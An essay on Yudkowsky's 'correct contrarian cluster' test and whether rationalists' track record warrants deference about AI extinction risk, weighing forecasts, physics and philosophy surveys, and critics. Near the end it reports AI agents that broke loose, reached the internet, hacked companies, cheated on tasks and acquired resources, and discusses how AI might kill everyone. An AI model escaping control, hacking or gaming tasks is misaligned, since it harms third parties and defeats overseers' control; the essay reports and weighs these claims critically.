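# Yudkowsky's "correct contrarian cluster" and whether to trust contrarians about AI risk

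## What Yudkowsky proposed in 2009

In December 2009, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence and human reasoning, proposed a way to find people who reject received opinion on some questions and tend to be right when they do. He called this group the "correct contrarian cluster" and thought it might be possible to identify its members. His method was to take a few contrarian questions whose answers seem certain, see who gets them right, and give extra weight to those people's other unusual beliefs. A contrarian view here is one that either most people or most experts in the relevant field reject, and the difference between the two matters a good deal.

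The proposal still attracts attention because of AI. Yudkowsky is best known for warning that advanced AI could destroy humanity, a warning that few AI researchers shared in 2009. Some readers now argue that he and the rationalists, the community that grew up around the blogs where he wrote, have earned trust about AI by being right about other odd things. Critics look at the rationalists' other odd beliefs and conclude that they have not earned that trust. The dispute is about deference, which means moving one's belief towards someone else's because of who holds it, without having judged the reasons. It also involves two claims about AI. The modest AI-risk claim is that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe and deserves serious attention. The strong claim, which Yudkowsky holds, is that superhuman AI built with anything like present methods would almost certainly kill everyone.

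In 2009 Yudkowsky had no academic post and worked at a small institute he had helped to found, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a critique of his forecasts, traces a substantial part of the case for founding the institute to his early belief that nanotechnology would soon cause human extinction by default. He had written for some years on Overcoming Bias, a blog he shared with the George Mason University economist Robin Hanson. Early in 2009 he moved to LessWrong, a new group blog where readers could post and vote on one another's work.

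### Why outsiders need a test

Yudkowsky wrote *The Correct Contrarian Cluster* (2009) as a sequel to his post "Contrarian Status Catch-22". The earlier post began with a remark by Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, who had told Yudkowsky that the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics bothered him less than its supporters' air of satisfaction. Yudkowsky saw this as an example of a general trap. He argued that the first people to support a true but strange idea are those who least mind breaking with the crowd. They tend to speak bluntly and to hold other strange ideas, such as libertarianism or cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them later). The idea becomes associated with these supporters, so cautious people avoid it.

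If this is right, an idea's cranky supporters are weaker evidence against it than they seem, because a true idea would attract cranks too. False ideas would also attract them, and an outsider still has to tell the two apart.

Hanson (2009) had put that problem to contrarians shortly before, in *Contrarian Excuses*. The post argued that contrarian views are on average less accurate than standard ones, so a neutral outsider should start by giving them a lower probability, though perhaps one high enough to justify a closer look. A contrarian who wants more than that should point to "outside indicators", signs that go along with being right and that an outsider can check without working through the whole argument. Hanson rejected the usual substitutes. The fact that critics laughed at Galileo shows only that contrarians are sometimes right. Pointing to the biases of standard experts doesn't help,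 because contrarians have at least as many. Nor does it help to write more pages than any critic will bother to answer, or to count only the critics who have read them all. Hanson did not argue this out of hostility to contrarians, and in *You May Be a Contrarian, but That Doesn't Necessarily Make You Correct* counts himself among those "especially eager to find ways that conventional wisdom could be wrong".

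Yudkowsky was pessimistic about judging contrarians by the kind of excuse they offer. He made one partial exception, taking notice when someone could show that the experts had ignored their own carefully gathered data for decades in favour of something more intuitive. His examples included Robyn Dawes's attack on psychoanalysis and Hanson's own work on medical spending. He added that he doesn't claim this about AI, so it was "not a plea I have use for myself". That disclaimer covers only this excuse, so readers can still apply the rest of the post to AI.

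### Two kinds of contrarian

Yudkowsky started from a guess that people who believe explosives brought down the World Trade Center are more likely than average to believe in homeopathy, though he admitted that he could cite no experiment. He reasoned that some lasting traits make people willing to state unpopular views, so a person with one contrarian view probably has others. He called this general tendency the c-factor, for "contrarian factor". He expected it to break down into smaller groupings on closer inspection, since someone with far-left contrarian views is unlikely to have far-right ones. He wrote that if a statistical analysis found that contrarian ideas form separate ideological clumps that do not correlate with each other, "then I'm wrong and no c-factor exists".

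A c-factor alone gives an outsider no reason to listen to anyone. Yudkowsky wanted a second quantity, the correct contrarian factor or cc-factor, which is a general tendency to hold contrarian views that are true. He explained it with two imaginary people who both believe in many-worlds. The first has learned some quantum mechanics and probability theory, understands why supporters call the theory simpler than its rivals, and has correctly judged that the physicists who mock it are not to be trusted on this point. The second thinks many-worlds means that everything imaginable exists somewhere, including a world where Jesus is Batman, and finds this cool. They share a belief but reached it through different habits of thought, which will also shape their other beliefs. Yudkowsky would bet that the first person is an atheist and that the second is sympathetic to homeopathy. He thought that people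 who judge a stranger's rationality from opinions posted online are judging almost entirely cc-factor.

Yudkowsky agreed that most of what the majority believes is true, and he asked why anyone should then bother looking for correct contrarians. He answered that the majority is wrong on a few subjects and that these errors do enormous harm. He listed religion, cryonics and diet, and blamed dietary scientists for millions of deaths.

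### The three test questions

To pick out the correct contrarians from the rest, Yudkowsky needed contrarian questions whose answers he considered about as certain as answers get. He called these questions "slam-dunks" and could think of three.

The first is atheism, and he answers that there is no god. Whether this view is contrarian depends on the group it is compared with. Luke Muehlhauser's *Is my view contrarian?* (2014) puts atheists at 2% of people in general and at 72.8% of the philosophers in one large survey.

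Yudkowsky's second example is many-worlds, and his answer is again yes. Quantum theory describes a physical system with a mathematical object, the wavefunction, which normally evolves into a combination of several possible outcomes. A measurement shows only one of them, and textbooks traditionally add a rule that the wavefunction "collapses" to that one. The many-worlds interpretation drops this rule, so all the outcomes happen and the observer becomes part of the combination, with a different version seeing each outcome. According to Aaronson's *Why Many-Worlds is not like Copernicanism*, supporters such as the physicist David Deutsch compare this to Copernican astronomy because, in their view, applying Occam's razor to the observed facts led to a vastly larger universe in both cases.

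The third is whether philosophical zombies, or p-zombies, are possible, and Yudkowsky's answer is no. A p-zombie is a being physically identical to a human that talks and behaves exactly as a human does but has no conscious experience. Nobody in the debate thinks such beings exist. The philosopher David Chalmers holds, as one commenter under the post pointed out, that they could have existed if the universe had had different laws. He argues from that possibility that consciousness is something over and above the physical.

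People dispute whether these three answers deserve the certainty he gave them. He required the answer to a test question to be true, but it did not have to be easy to reach. A reader objected that someone who cannot follow the mathematics of quantum theory should not find many-worlds obvious. The reply in the comments was that respondents are responsible for reaching the right answer, either by doing the mathematics or by choosing the right physicists to trust. On that reading, the test rewards deferring to the right experts as much as thinking well.

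Yudkowsky was surer of other answers, such as yes to natural selection and no to explosives in the World Trade Center, but he set them aside as the wrong kind of controversy for fine-tuning. He probably did so because too many people get them right for the answers to distinguish between members of the group he cared about.

### The imagined poll

With the test questions fixed, the rest is statistics. Yudkowsky imagined writing down a long list of contrarian views, including some he was unsure about himself, and polling ten thousand intellectuals on all of them. The first tool he would try on the answers was singular value decomposition, which had done well at predicting how Netflix customers would rate films. Put the answers in a table with a row for each person and a column for each question. The technique looks for a small number of hidden dimensions that reproduce the table as closely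 as possible. It gives every person a score on each dimension and every question a weight, and estimates a person's answer by multiplying score by weight and adding up across the dimensions:

answer of person *i* to question *j* ≈ *s*ᵢ₁*w*ⱼ₁ + *s*ᵢ₂*w*ⱼ₂ + …

Yudkowsky hoped that one dimension would turn out to be a "correctness factor", but the analysis doesn't show what each dimension represents. The first dimension is the one along which people differ most. A commenter who wanted to run the same analysis on a quiz about cognitive biases wondered whether the first dimension would just separate liberals from conservatives. The test questions help identify the right dimension. If atheism, many-worlds and disbelief in zombies all load heavily on one dimension, that dimension is the candidate for the correctness factor.

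Yudkowsky said that if people who pass all three tests were much more likely to think cold fusion is real than the average contrarian with an opinion on both zombies and cold fusion, he would take notice and consider looking into cold fusion more deeply. He did not say he would believe in it. As a smaller test, he suggested telephoning a thousand economists in the middle of the slump, asking each whether many-worlds is correct, and seeing whether those with a firm "yes" had a different view of the recovery from those who said "no" and from economists at large. One commenter predicted that the economists best at forecasting the stock market would ask what a many-worlds interpretation is.

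Yudkowsky had never heard of anyone running such a survey. He thought people do something like it informally whenever they notice that many of their clever acquaintances take cryonics seriously and wonder whether they should too.

Yudkowsky meant the method for use "failing analysis of actual arguments". He thought judgements about who is arguing should supplement the arguments without replacing them, or as he put it, "meta should be spice, not meat". He also saw a major problem with his three questions, because they have more in common with one another than any of them has with dietary science. He attributed this to their logical, formal character, which was also what made him so sure of them. To reduce the problem, he suggested widening the list, for example by adding scepticism about Rorschach ink-blot tests. But each less certain question added raises the chance that one of the official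 answers is wrong.

### An invented example

A made-up example shows how much these last two worries matter. Suppose 200 of 1,000 contrarians are careful and the other 800 are indiscriminate, ready to take up almost any unpopular idea. A careful person answers a test question correctly with probability 0.8, an indiscriminate one with probability 0.3. On a single question, 160 careful people and 240 indiscriminate ones pass, so the share of careful people rises from 20% of the original group to 40% of those who passed.

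Two more questions help a great deal if they are independent, meaning that within each group, passing one doesn't make a person more likely to pass the next. About 102 careful people (200 × 0.8³) and about 22 of the others (800 × 0.3³) then pass all three, so 83% of those left are careful. But if all three questions measure the same thing, such as a taste for materialist explanations, everyone who passes the first also passes the other two. The same 400 people are left, and the careful share stays at 40%.

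Suppose someone who passed now makes a new and unusual claim, and that careful people are right about such claims 60% of the time and the others 10%. Without any test, a contrarian's claim has a 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 20% chance of being true. The same calculation gives the rest of the table.

| What the person has passed | Chance the person is careful | Chance the new claim is true |
|---|---|---|
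| Nothing yet | 20% | 20% |
| One question | 40% | 30% |
| Three independent questions | 83% | 51% |
| Three questions that measure the same thing | 40% | 30% |
| Two sound questions and one with the wrong official answer, all independent | 34% | 27% |

In the last row, the third question's answer key is wrong, so a careful person "passes" it only 20% of the time and an indiscriminate person 70%. Someone who trusts the key will think a person who passes all three questions is 83% likely to be careful. The true probability is 34%, which is lower than after passing a single good question.

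Every figure in the right-hand column also depends on the gap between 60% and 10%, which is the cc-factor. If both were 20%, no number of passes would change the claim's probability. The imagined poll could not measure this gap on the questions people most want answered. It could show that people who pass the tests lean towards cold fusion, but not whether they are right, because nobody has settled that question.

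One commenter suggested replacing the test questions with fifty contrarian predictions about the coming year and seeing who did well. This would judge people by their track record, meaning their past claims, right or wrong, that events have since settled. Another commenter objected that if Americans in 2000 had forecast their country's next eight years, the pessimists would have scored best, regardless of how well they reasoned.

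### How AI risk came into it

Yudkowsky did not use the method to argue for his views on AI in the post. The people who used it that way were mainly readers, some of them close to him. In 2014 Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, cited both Hanson's post and Yudkowsky's and asked whether his own view was contrarian. He thought artificial general intelligence, AI able to do the full range of human intellectual work, would most likely have extremely bad long-run effects. A survey of heavily cited AI researchers suggested that his view differed somewhat from theirs. He doubted that most of them had thought much about the long run, but he conceded that the people who had, himself included, had no uniquely good record of predicting it and were not among the superforecasters, people whose tournament forecasts had proved unusually accurate.

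More recent admirers tend to cite forecasts rather than quantum mechanics. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, Matthews cites past predictions about AI itself as evidence that many people in the AI-risk milieu are "startlingly good at predicting the future".

About a decade after the 2009 post, commenters reversed its method, using AI as the test question and physics as the subject on which Yudkowsky should get the benefit of the doubt. One reader complained that an amateur had no business treating many-worlds as settled. Another answered that Yudkowsky, also as an amateur, seemed to have been right about the importance of AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want. One reply objected that strong evidence of his being right about AI would be all of us being dead. A further reply called that a poor standard for judging global catastrophic risks and pointed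 instead to the prominent researchers his arguments had helped persuade.

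## The case for crediting rationalists on AI risk

People who apply Yudkowsky's idea to AI seldom write it out step by step. Written out, their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Rationalists held several views that most people, or most experts, mocked at first and later came to accept.
2. The habits of thought that led them to those views also led them to their view of AI.
3. Habits that lead people to correct unpopular views on some subjects tend to do so on others.
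4. So an outsider who can't judge the arguments about AI should have more confidence in what rationalists say about it, or should at least look into it.

Defenders usually leave the third premise unstated. It is again the cc-factor, and the first two premises don't support the conclusion without it. That conclusion combines two claims of very different strength, that the contrarians' view is worth looking into and that we should defer to them. Looking into a view takes an afternoon, and Hanson had already allowed that an improbable contrarian view might deserve that much. Deferring to the people who hold it requires better evidence.

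There are also two ways to support the first premise. In the 2009 version, rationalists earn credit by giving the right answers about God, many-worlds and zombies. But physicists and philosophers still argue about many-worlds and zombies, so nobody can yet say that the mockers have changed their minds. The answers will mainly impress readers who already agree with Yudkowsky. Most defenders now point to a track record instead, which an outsider can check without taking a position on quantum mechanics.

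### COVID-19 and cryptocurrency

In an online exchange in late 2025, one defender wrote that rationalists were "early to crypto, early to AI, early to Covid". The same person agreed that several cults had grown up around the community, but wanted critics to count its successes as well.

A critic in the exchange checked the claim about COVID-19 against LessWrong's posts from the time. Shops in many North American cities had begun selling out of face masks in January 2020, well before the site's first post on the virus. That post, by a self-described "prepper", was cautious and recommended vitamins. The next came on 5 February. The critic found no really worried posts until the middle or end of that month, though *The New York Times* had reported on 2 February that many leading infectious disease experts thought a pandemic likely. On 25 February LessWrong readers discussed when the Center for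 Applied Rationality, a training organisation close to the community, should cancel an in-person workshop. The top answer drew on official guidance and advised cancelling once officials had confirmed spread in the United States and begun to announce measures such as school closures.

This search covered one website and would miss what people said in private or on other blogs. Within those limits, it supports a weaker claim than defenders make. The rationalists who were worried in late February were two or three weeks ahead of the closures but somewhat behind the experts in the newspaper. They did well by listening to specialists early. That skill is useful, but it differs from the one needed to believe Yudkowsky about AI in 2009, which meant setting aside what most specialists thought.

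Nobody in the exchange offered dates for cryptocurrency. The critic replied only that it had attracted many enthusiasts over a long time. Even a dated post would be hard to evaluate, because although people who bought bitcoin early and kept it made a lot of money, one good investment is weak evidence of judgement unless we know what else they were enthusiastic about.

### The record on AI itself

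For most defenders, the main evidence is now AI itself, and some of them started out as sceptics. Matthews, then a journalist, went to a conference of effective altruists in 2015. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and its membership overlaps with the rationalists'. He thought of effective altruists as people who bought malaria nets, but most of those he met wanted to talk about AI. In an article for Vox, he worried that they were being distracted by a technology that did not exist. The people he met included Chris Olah, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, and Buck Shlegeris, who founded the AI-safety group Redwood Research.

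Matthews now thinks he was plainly wrong. He had discounted the worry because he assumed that if AI mattered so much, computer scientists would be issuing joint warnings and insurers would be preparing for a shock, and neither was happening. He has since concluded that these groups were worse at prediction than he had supposed, or less interested in it. He now trusts the people who were predicting transformative AI over a decade ago "much, much more", though he calls this a "blunt heuristic". His change of mind is fairly modest in practice. In 2015 he would have dismissed a forecast of 30% annual economic growth outright, and today he is still extremely sceptical of it. He also now works for the grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy, which funds work on AI safety, so he is no longer a neutral outsider.

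Readers of the essay disagreed about how much credit the community should get. One reader, who had once thought a forecast of human-level AI by 2047 "ludicrously optimistic", now accepted that the AI-safety people had been right about progress but considered their effect on the risk "a different debate". Another asked whether Yudkowsky's recent book on AI contained many ideas that *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey* had not already covered. I think Matthews's story answers most of this objection, because the people in it staked their careers on a forecast that film-makers had only used as a plot.

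A third reader, who had not checked the history, suggested that the community may have helped to bring about what it predicted, by introducing DeepMind's founders to one another and encouraging the creation of OpenAI. If so, the arrival of powerful AI is a less independent test of the community's judgement.

According to late comments under *The Correct Contrarian Cluster*, Yudkowsky's arguments had helped persuade Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, and Russell was convincing Yoshua Bengio and Judea Pearl, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. A commenter had earlier objected that only a minority agreed with Yudkowsky, and that "any number of (contradictory!) ideas" would seem right if having some supporters were enough.

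Agreement from converts like these is stronger evidence than agreement from many lay admirers, because these experts could have spotted a technical mistake. But the commenter listed only experts who were persuaded. To weigh their agreement, an outsider would also need to know how many equally good researchers read the same arguments and were not persuaded.

Some former sceptics also changed their minds for reasons that had little to do with the community's arguments. Aaronson, in *On being wrong about AI*, writes that he "updated, hard" during the pandemic, once he saw the empirical case that a revolution in generative AI was close. He then took a two-year position at OpenAI to work on safety. His change of mind is good evidence about AI, but weaker evidence about whether he should have trusted Yudkowsky ten years earlier.

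### Forecasts of AI progress

People who credit rationalists on AI risk often point to Daniel Kokotajlo's "What 2026 Looks Like", a story he wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, about how AI would develop up to 2026. The philosopher Dan Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, cites a later evaluation on LessWrong and judges that the scenario has "held up surprisingly well".

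Kokotajlo later led the writing of *AI 2027*, a more detailed scenario published in April 2025 that ends, in one version, with AI killing nearly everyone. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) scored its first year themselves in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They found that most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule, but that progress on the quantitative measures had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. They raised that estimate to about 75% in July 2026 as more data came in. At 75%, a development that the scenario places twelve months away takes sixteen.

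They also revised their expectations about later years. According to FutureSearch, a forecasting company that worked on the original timeline, Kokotajlo's median date for AI that outperforms the best engineers at AI companies had moved back to late 2029 by January 2026. *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (Wennerberg 2026) reports that by November the group was expecting a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027. An outsider who had trusted these forecasters would have been right about the direction of AI but unsure by several years about its speed.

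They would still have done better than people who trusted more conventional authorities. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with what happened over eighteen months. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most. AI experts underestimated it less, and Todd underestimated it too. Company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic, and a reader who took their "six months" to mean six to eighteen months would have forecast well.

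This helps the defenders' case against conventional experts, but it also shows that a good record of predicting the speed of AI progress doesn't favour one view of the danger, since the company leaders are building the technology that Yudkowsky expects to kill everyone.

Bregman (2026), in *Yes, you should panic about AI*, makes the argument most bluntly. He asks readers to imagine choosing between experts who say reasonable things and have been wrong for over a decade and experts who say insane things and have been right. But his first group consists of people who think AI is a hoax or a bubble. Someone can reject that view, accept that progress has been very fast, and still doubt that catastrophe is near.

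Williams is such a person. He accepts that the "crazy AI people", an affectionate term, have forecast AI capabilities better than many of their critics, and he cites a 2022 tournament in which superforecasters badly underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. He also points out that the length of software tasks AI systems can complete with a 50% success rate has doubled every three to four months since 2024, compared with roughly every seven months over the whole period since 2019. He is impatient with sceptics who say AI can't do things it already does.

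He doubts a package of three predictions: that AI will soon automate most AI research, that this will quickly produce superintelligence, and that superintelligence will transform the world very soon afterwards. His first reason is that such extreme events are rare, so predicting one requires unusually strong evidence. He doesn't think his reasons are decisive. He says they show at most that the believers are wrong about speed and scale, and he wants governments to take seriously the chance that the believers are right. None of the three predictions is that AI will kill everyone, so even his generous verdict on the record doesn't support that stronger claim.

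Selection is also a problem. So many people have made predictions about technology that anyone who looks for successful ones afterwards will find some. In *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, Luu recalls reviewing well-known futurists' predictions in 2022 and finding both the reasoning and the results generally wrong. Kokotajlo's scenario is more impressive than a lucky one-line guess because it made many claims at once, but a fair assessment of the community would also include its less successful forecasts.

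Recht (2026), in *The Reverent in the Right*, complains that people treat successful forecasters as if they had some secret power while dismissing critics of the industry as "haters". He thinks the critiques on a reading list he made in 2019 have also held up. One is an essay by Ted Chiang that describes fear of a godlike AI as a way for engineers to avoid thinking about capitalism and concentrated power. These critiques may have held up, but a diagnosis like Chiang's has no date attached and no agreed test that could show it was wrong, so it is much harder to score than a prediction about a mathematics exam.

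### How unusual the AI view is now

When Muehlhauser asked in 2014 whether his view of AI was contrarian, he thought it was unusually pessimistic even compared with the views of careful people he knew who had studied the question. He also worried about who counted as an expert. People who don't expect advanced AI soon are unlikely to make a career of studying its effects, so a survey of specialists would partly reflect who chose to enter the field.

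The Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement largely avoids that problem. It put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio and Ilya Sutskever. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) describes them as the three most cited living scientists in AI. They had made their names by building AI systems and had not entered the field out of fear of them. After 2023 it was hard to say that serious AI researchers reject the modest AI-risk claim.

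The public may view AI risk differently. At a talk by a left-wing critic of technology, Wennerberg asked why protesters against data centres had so little to do with activists worried about extinction, and the audience laughed. Wennerberg concludes that very few people outside a small "rationalist-adjacent" community take the doomsayers very seriously. This is one person's impression, and the people at such a talk are unlikely to be typical. It also concerns predictions of apocalypse, so it is weak evidence of how many people accept the modest claim.

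### From the modest claim to the strong one

Campaigners often cite the modest claim, which is respectable, to get people to consider the strong one. *The Problem*, an introduction to the subject by MIRI staff and colleagues, quotes the 2023 statement and then immediately gives their own view that, with anything like current methods, "the expected outcome is human extinction". The LessWrong post *today might be my last birthday*, about the "omnicidal race to superintelligence", lists the statement and Hinton's warnings among the things that make it easier to get people's attention.

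This is a fair way to get attention, since people who think extinction is likely deserve a hearing if leading scientists think it is possible. Bensinger and colleagues also give separate arguments for their conclusion: AI won't stop at human level, superintelligent systems will very likely pursue goals, and those goals will very likely be the wrong ones. But a hurried reader could easily think the signatories had endorsed the conclusion too.

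Agreement on the modest claim makes the strong one more likely, but can still leave it improbable. The strong claim implies the modest one, but not vice versa. Suppose a reader gives the modest claim a 50% chance of being true and the strong claim 5%. If the reader then becomes certain of the modest claim, the probability of the strong one should double to 5/50, or 10%. The reader should lower that estimate on learning that many of the experts who accept the modest claim reject the strong one.

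It is not always easy to tell from their numbers whether they do reject it. Bensinger and colleagues quote Hinton as saying that a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity within twenty years would be reasonable, and elsewhere that he actually thinks the risk is above 50%. Wennerberg quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, as putting the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Shlegeris's figure is about 20% for the coming year, though he includes enslavement and the collateral damage from wars or released bioweapons. Gioino (2026), in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade*, reports that Soares, MIRI's president, thinks humanity more likely than not has less than ten years left.

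These are estimates of what will happen, whereas the strong claim is about what would happen if someone built superhuman AI. A person could give a low figure because they expect nobody to build it in time. But someone who expects superhuman AI within the decade and puts the risk at 10% or 20% does not believe the strong claim. An outsider who defers to "the AI people" as a group therefore gets a wide range of estimates, with Yudkowsky's near one end.

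Kaveh (2026), in *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*, thinks the argument for extinction skips its most important part, which is how an AI would kill everyone. Kaveh, a physicist and science-fiction writer, accepts that superintelligence is possible and doesn't oppose more caution in building it, but objects that writers give tens of thousands of words to how AI might come to have the wrong goals and only two or three vague paragraphs to how it would then kill us. Kaveh denies that the physical world is like chess, where a player can be sure of losing to a much stronger opponent without knowing which moves will do it, because a machine civilisation would have to move enormous quantities of material around the globe and prepare a worldwide attack without anyone noticing.

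Bensinger and colleagues put more weight on how quickly AI can leave people behind. They write that in a year, AI went from never beating the weakest Go professionals to never losing to the strongest. Readers' views of the strong claim will depend a good deal on whether they think that kind of advantage carries over from Go to factories and armies. The record on AI forecasts doesn't settle that question.

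Yudkowsky and Soares made their case to a general audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). A year later, they reviewed that case with Duncan Sabien in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (2026). The review describes an Anthropic model that could hack at the level of a nation state, and OpenAI agents that broke loose in May, reached the internet and were hacking other companies by July. The agents coordinated to cheat on tasks and acquire resources.

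Those events support the authors on an important point, since AI systems built with present methods did seek resources and act against their makers' wishes. They make the modest claim very hard to dismiss. But Kaveh could accept that all of these events happened and still ask how such systems would go on to kill everyone.

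## The case against: doubtful test questions and circular trust

Yudkowsky decided which answers counted as correct in his 2009 test, and critics complain that it therefore finds people who agree with him, whether or not they are right. The comments under *The Correct Contrarian Cluster* contain a small example. One reader thought that the biologist Richard Dawkins passed the many-worlds test, allowing for "a lack of training in physics". Another replied that this "considerably increases my respect for Dawkins as a general rationalist" and made it more likely that someone from Yudkowsky's institute should contact him. Dawkins gained this respect by agreeing with the people judging him, without showing any new skill at physics.

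That would do little harm if the official answers were as certain as Yudkowsky thought. Atheism is the least problematic answer, since most philosophers accept it, but one of Yudkowsky's own examples doesn't fit it. He named four writers who had shown that experts were ignoring their own data, including Eric Falkenstein, who writes about financial risk. A later commenter pointed out that Falkenstein wrote in 2016 that he had converted to Christianity and did not believe in evolution by natural selection. One exception can't refute a statistical tendency, but it matters more when there are only four examples.

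### Many-worlds

The fullest objection in 2009 came from a commenter who had spent "many years" studying interpretations of quantum theory. Yudkowsky had treated the choice as one between a wavefunction that collapses and one that doesn't. The commenter agreed that Yudkowsky would have a point if those were the only options. But there are others, such as Bohmian mechanics, in which particles always have definite positions, and John Cramer's transactional interpretation, in which causes run both forwards and backwards in time.

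The commenter also denied that many-worlds is as simple as it looks, because its supporters still have to say which parts of the wavefunction count as worlds, and they disagree about that. Completing the theory, on this view, would mean adding a lot of structure or staying vague about what a world is. One reader answered that this was a complaint about the name and offered to call the theory "much-world". Another, apparently referring to the commenter's own preferred theory, wrote that advocating "quantum monadology" was "surely a technical foul" and counted it as evidence for the cc-factor, so disputing the test's answer was held against the commenter.

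A later defender put Yudkowsky's case more carefully. In this version, Yudkowsky claims that many physicists misapply Occam's razor by treating extra worlds as extra complexity, because nobody trained them in the formal theory of simplicity. He does not claim to be better at physics than they are. A sceptic replied that it is easier to show that physicists reject a theory for a bad reason than to show that the theory is true, particularly when it has several rivals. That seems right, and it matters here because the theory can serve as a test answer only if it is true.

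Physicists are far from agreeing on how to interpret quantum mechanics. In 2025 *Nature* e-mailed more than 15,000 researchers whose recent papers involved quantum mechanics and received over 1,100 responses. Scientific American's *Physicists Can't Agree on What Quantum Mechanics Says about Reality* (2025), a reprint of *Nature*'s report, gives 36% for the Copenhagen interpretation, the usual textbook approach, and 15% for many-worlds. Only 24% of respondents thought their favoured interpretation was correct, while the others considered it adequate or useful. Support for many-worlds was lower in other polls, at 11% of 1,675 respondents in the *Big Mysteries Survey* (2026) and 6% of 149 physicists in a 2016 poll that *Notes on Crowther and the "Interpretation" of Quantum Mechanics* (2025) summarises. Support among philosophers is slightly higher, at 19% according to *What physicists believe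 about quantum mechanics*.

A survey can't settle which interpretation is correct, and one of *Nature*'s findings helps Yudkowsky's case. Only 20% of respondents who had done research in philosophy or quantum foundations chose Copenhagen, so the leading view has the least support among those who have studied the question most. That is a reason to doubt Copenhagen, but many-worlds is only one of the alternatives.

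In the invented example of the 2009 method, passing two sound, independent questions raises the chance that a contrarian is careful from 20% to 64%. If many-worlds is added as a third question, a "yes" can raise or lower that figure, depending on how likely the outsider already thought many-worlds was to be true. The figure stays at 64% for an outsider who thought it as likely to be false as true, and falls to about 45% for one who takes *Nature*'s 15% as the probability that it is true.

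### Zombies

Yudkowsky's "no" to zombies has more support. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey of philosophers, about 24% said that zombies are metaphysically possible, 37% that they are conceivable but not possible, and 16% that they are not conceivable. Slightly more than half therefore agree with him, so his answer is correct if judged by majority vote, but it is hardly contrarian among philosophers. It may be more contrarian among specialists. In his post *Zombies! Zombies?*, he wrote that a substantial fraction of philosophers of consciousness, "possibly a majority", accept that zombies are possible.

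The wording of the question also causes trouble. Chalmers and Yudkowsky could both answer "no" to "P-zombies, yes or no?", so a pollster would have to ask whether zombies are *possible*. According to the commenter who defended Chalmers, the dispute is then about how to reason about worlds with different laws. That is not obviously the skill an outsider wants in an adviser about AI.

Critics also dispute whether Yudkowsky reached his answer by a good argument. The blogger omnizoid attacked the argument in *Eliezer Yudkowsky Is Frequently, Confidently, Egregiously Wrong* (2023). Yudkowsky argues that if zombies are possible, consciousness must have no effects, since removing it would change nothing. It would then be an extraordinary coincidence, he says, that people's talk about consciousness matches their experience. Omnizoid objects that this refutes only epiphenomenalism, the view that consciousness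 causes nothing. Someone who thinks consciousness moves atoms can still imagine a world in which something else moves the same atoms in the same way, without any experience. Chalmers had made much the same objection in a comment to Yudkowsky, adding that he does not favour epiphenomenalism.

Yudkowsky replies that the imagined zombie contains all the physical causes of its behaviour, including the causes of its talk about consciousness. So, he argues, whatever the zombie lacks can't be what makes people talk about consciousness, and philosophers who say otherwise have lost track of their own thought experiment. A reader with a doctorate in the philosophy of consciousness agreed with omnizoid that Yudkowsky had made a mistake, but didn't think it was elementary, because many professionals also think that the possibility of zombies leads to epiphenomenalism given some plausible assumptions.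 Another reader thought omnizoid had misunderstood Yudkowsky and Yudkowsky was right.

The test is meant to find people who reach true answers by careful thought. If omnizoid and Chalmers are right, Yudkowsky himself did not do so on this question.

### Diet, and the quarrel between Hallquist and Alexander

Yudkowsky's complaint about dietary scientists relied on Gary Taubes, a science journalist who blames obesity on refined carbohydrates, though diet was not one of the three test questions. In 2015 the blogger Topher Hallquist discussed this in an article that accused the LessWrong community of "crackpot tendencies" and of being "against scientific rationality". Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and probably the best-known rationalist writer after Yudkowsky, replied at length in *Contra Hallquist On Scientific Rationality* (2015).

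Alexander counted four complaints from Hallquist, the first being that Yudkowsky presents many-worlds as settled without pointing readers to opposing views. Alexander found passages where Yudkowsky does point readers to them, including a warning that "a sizable community of scientists" disputes his realist view of quantum mechanics. In the same warning, Yudkowsky guesses that realism is probably the majority view among theoretical physicists. A later *Nature* survey found that 36% of respondents thought the wavefunction was real and 47% thought it was only a useful tool, though it polled a wider group than theorists. Alexander declined to judge the physics, saying he knew nothing about it.

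Hallquist's second complaint was that Yudkowsky treats hard philosophical problems as easy and philosophers as fools for not having solved them. Alexander replied that Hallquist does the same. Hallquist claimed to have seen through a famous argument for God at about twelve, and dismissed Aquinas, who had persuaded most of Europe's best minds for five hundred years. Philosophy, Alexander wrote, is hard in a way that makes it seem "easy and obvious to each individual person involved". This is a fair defence of Yudkowsky's character, but it weakens his test, because if everyone finds their own philosophical views obvious, the feeling of certainty is a poor guide to which questions belong in the answer key.

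Hallquist, who had signed up for cryonics, called Yudkowsky "sure" that it will work. Alexander, who had not signed up, showed that Yudkowsky's 80–90% estimate covers only the core technology. He guessed that Yudkowsky's overall estimate would be nearer 7%, after allowing for bankruptcies and the chance that humanity won't last long enough to revive anyone.

The argument about diet was the longest. Alexander explained Taubes's theory by comparing refined carbohydrates to orange soda secretly laced with Clozaril, a psychiatric drug that makes many patients so hungry that they gain a lot of weight. People who drank the soda would get fat by eating more, but the useful advice would be to stop drinking it. Alexander thought it inexcusable that Hallquist had read two of Taubes's books and could find no coherent explanation in them.

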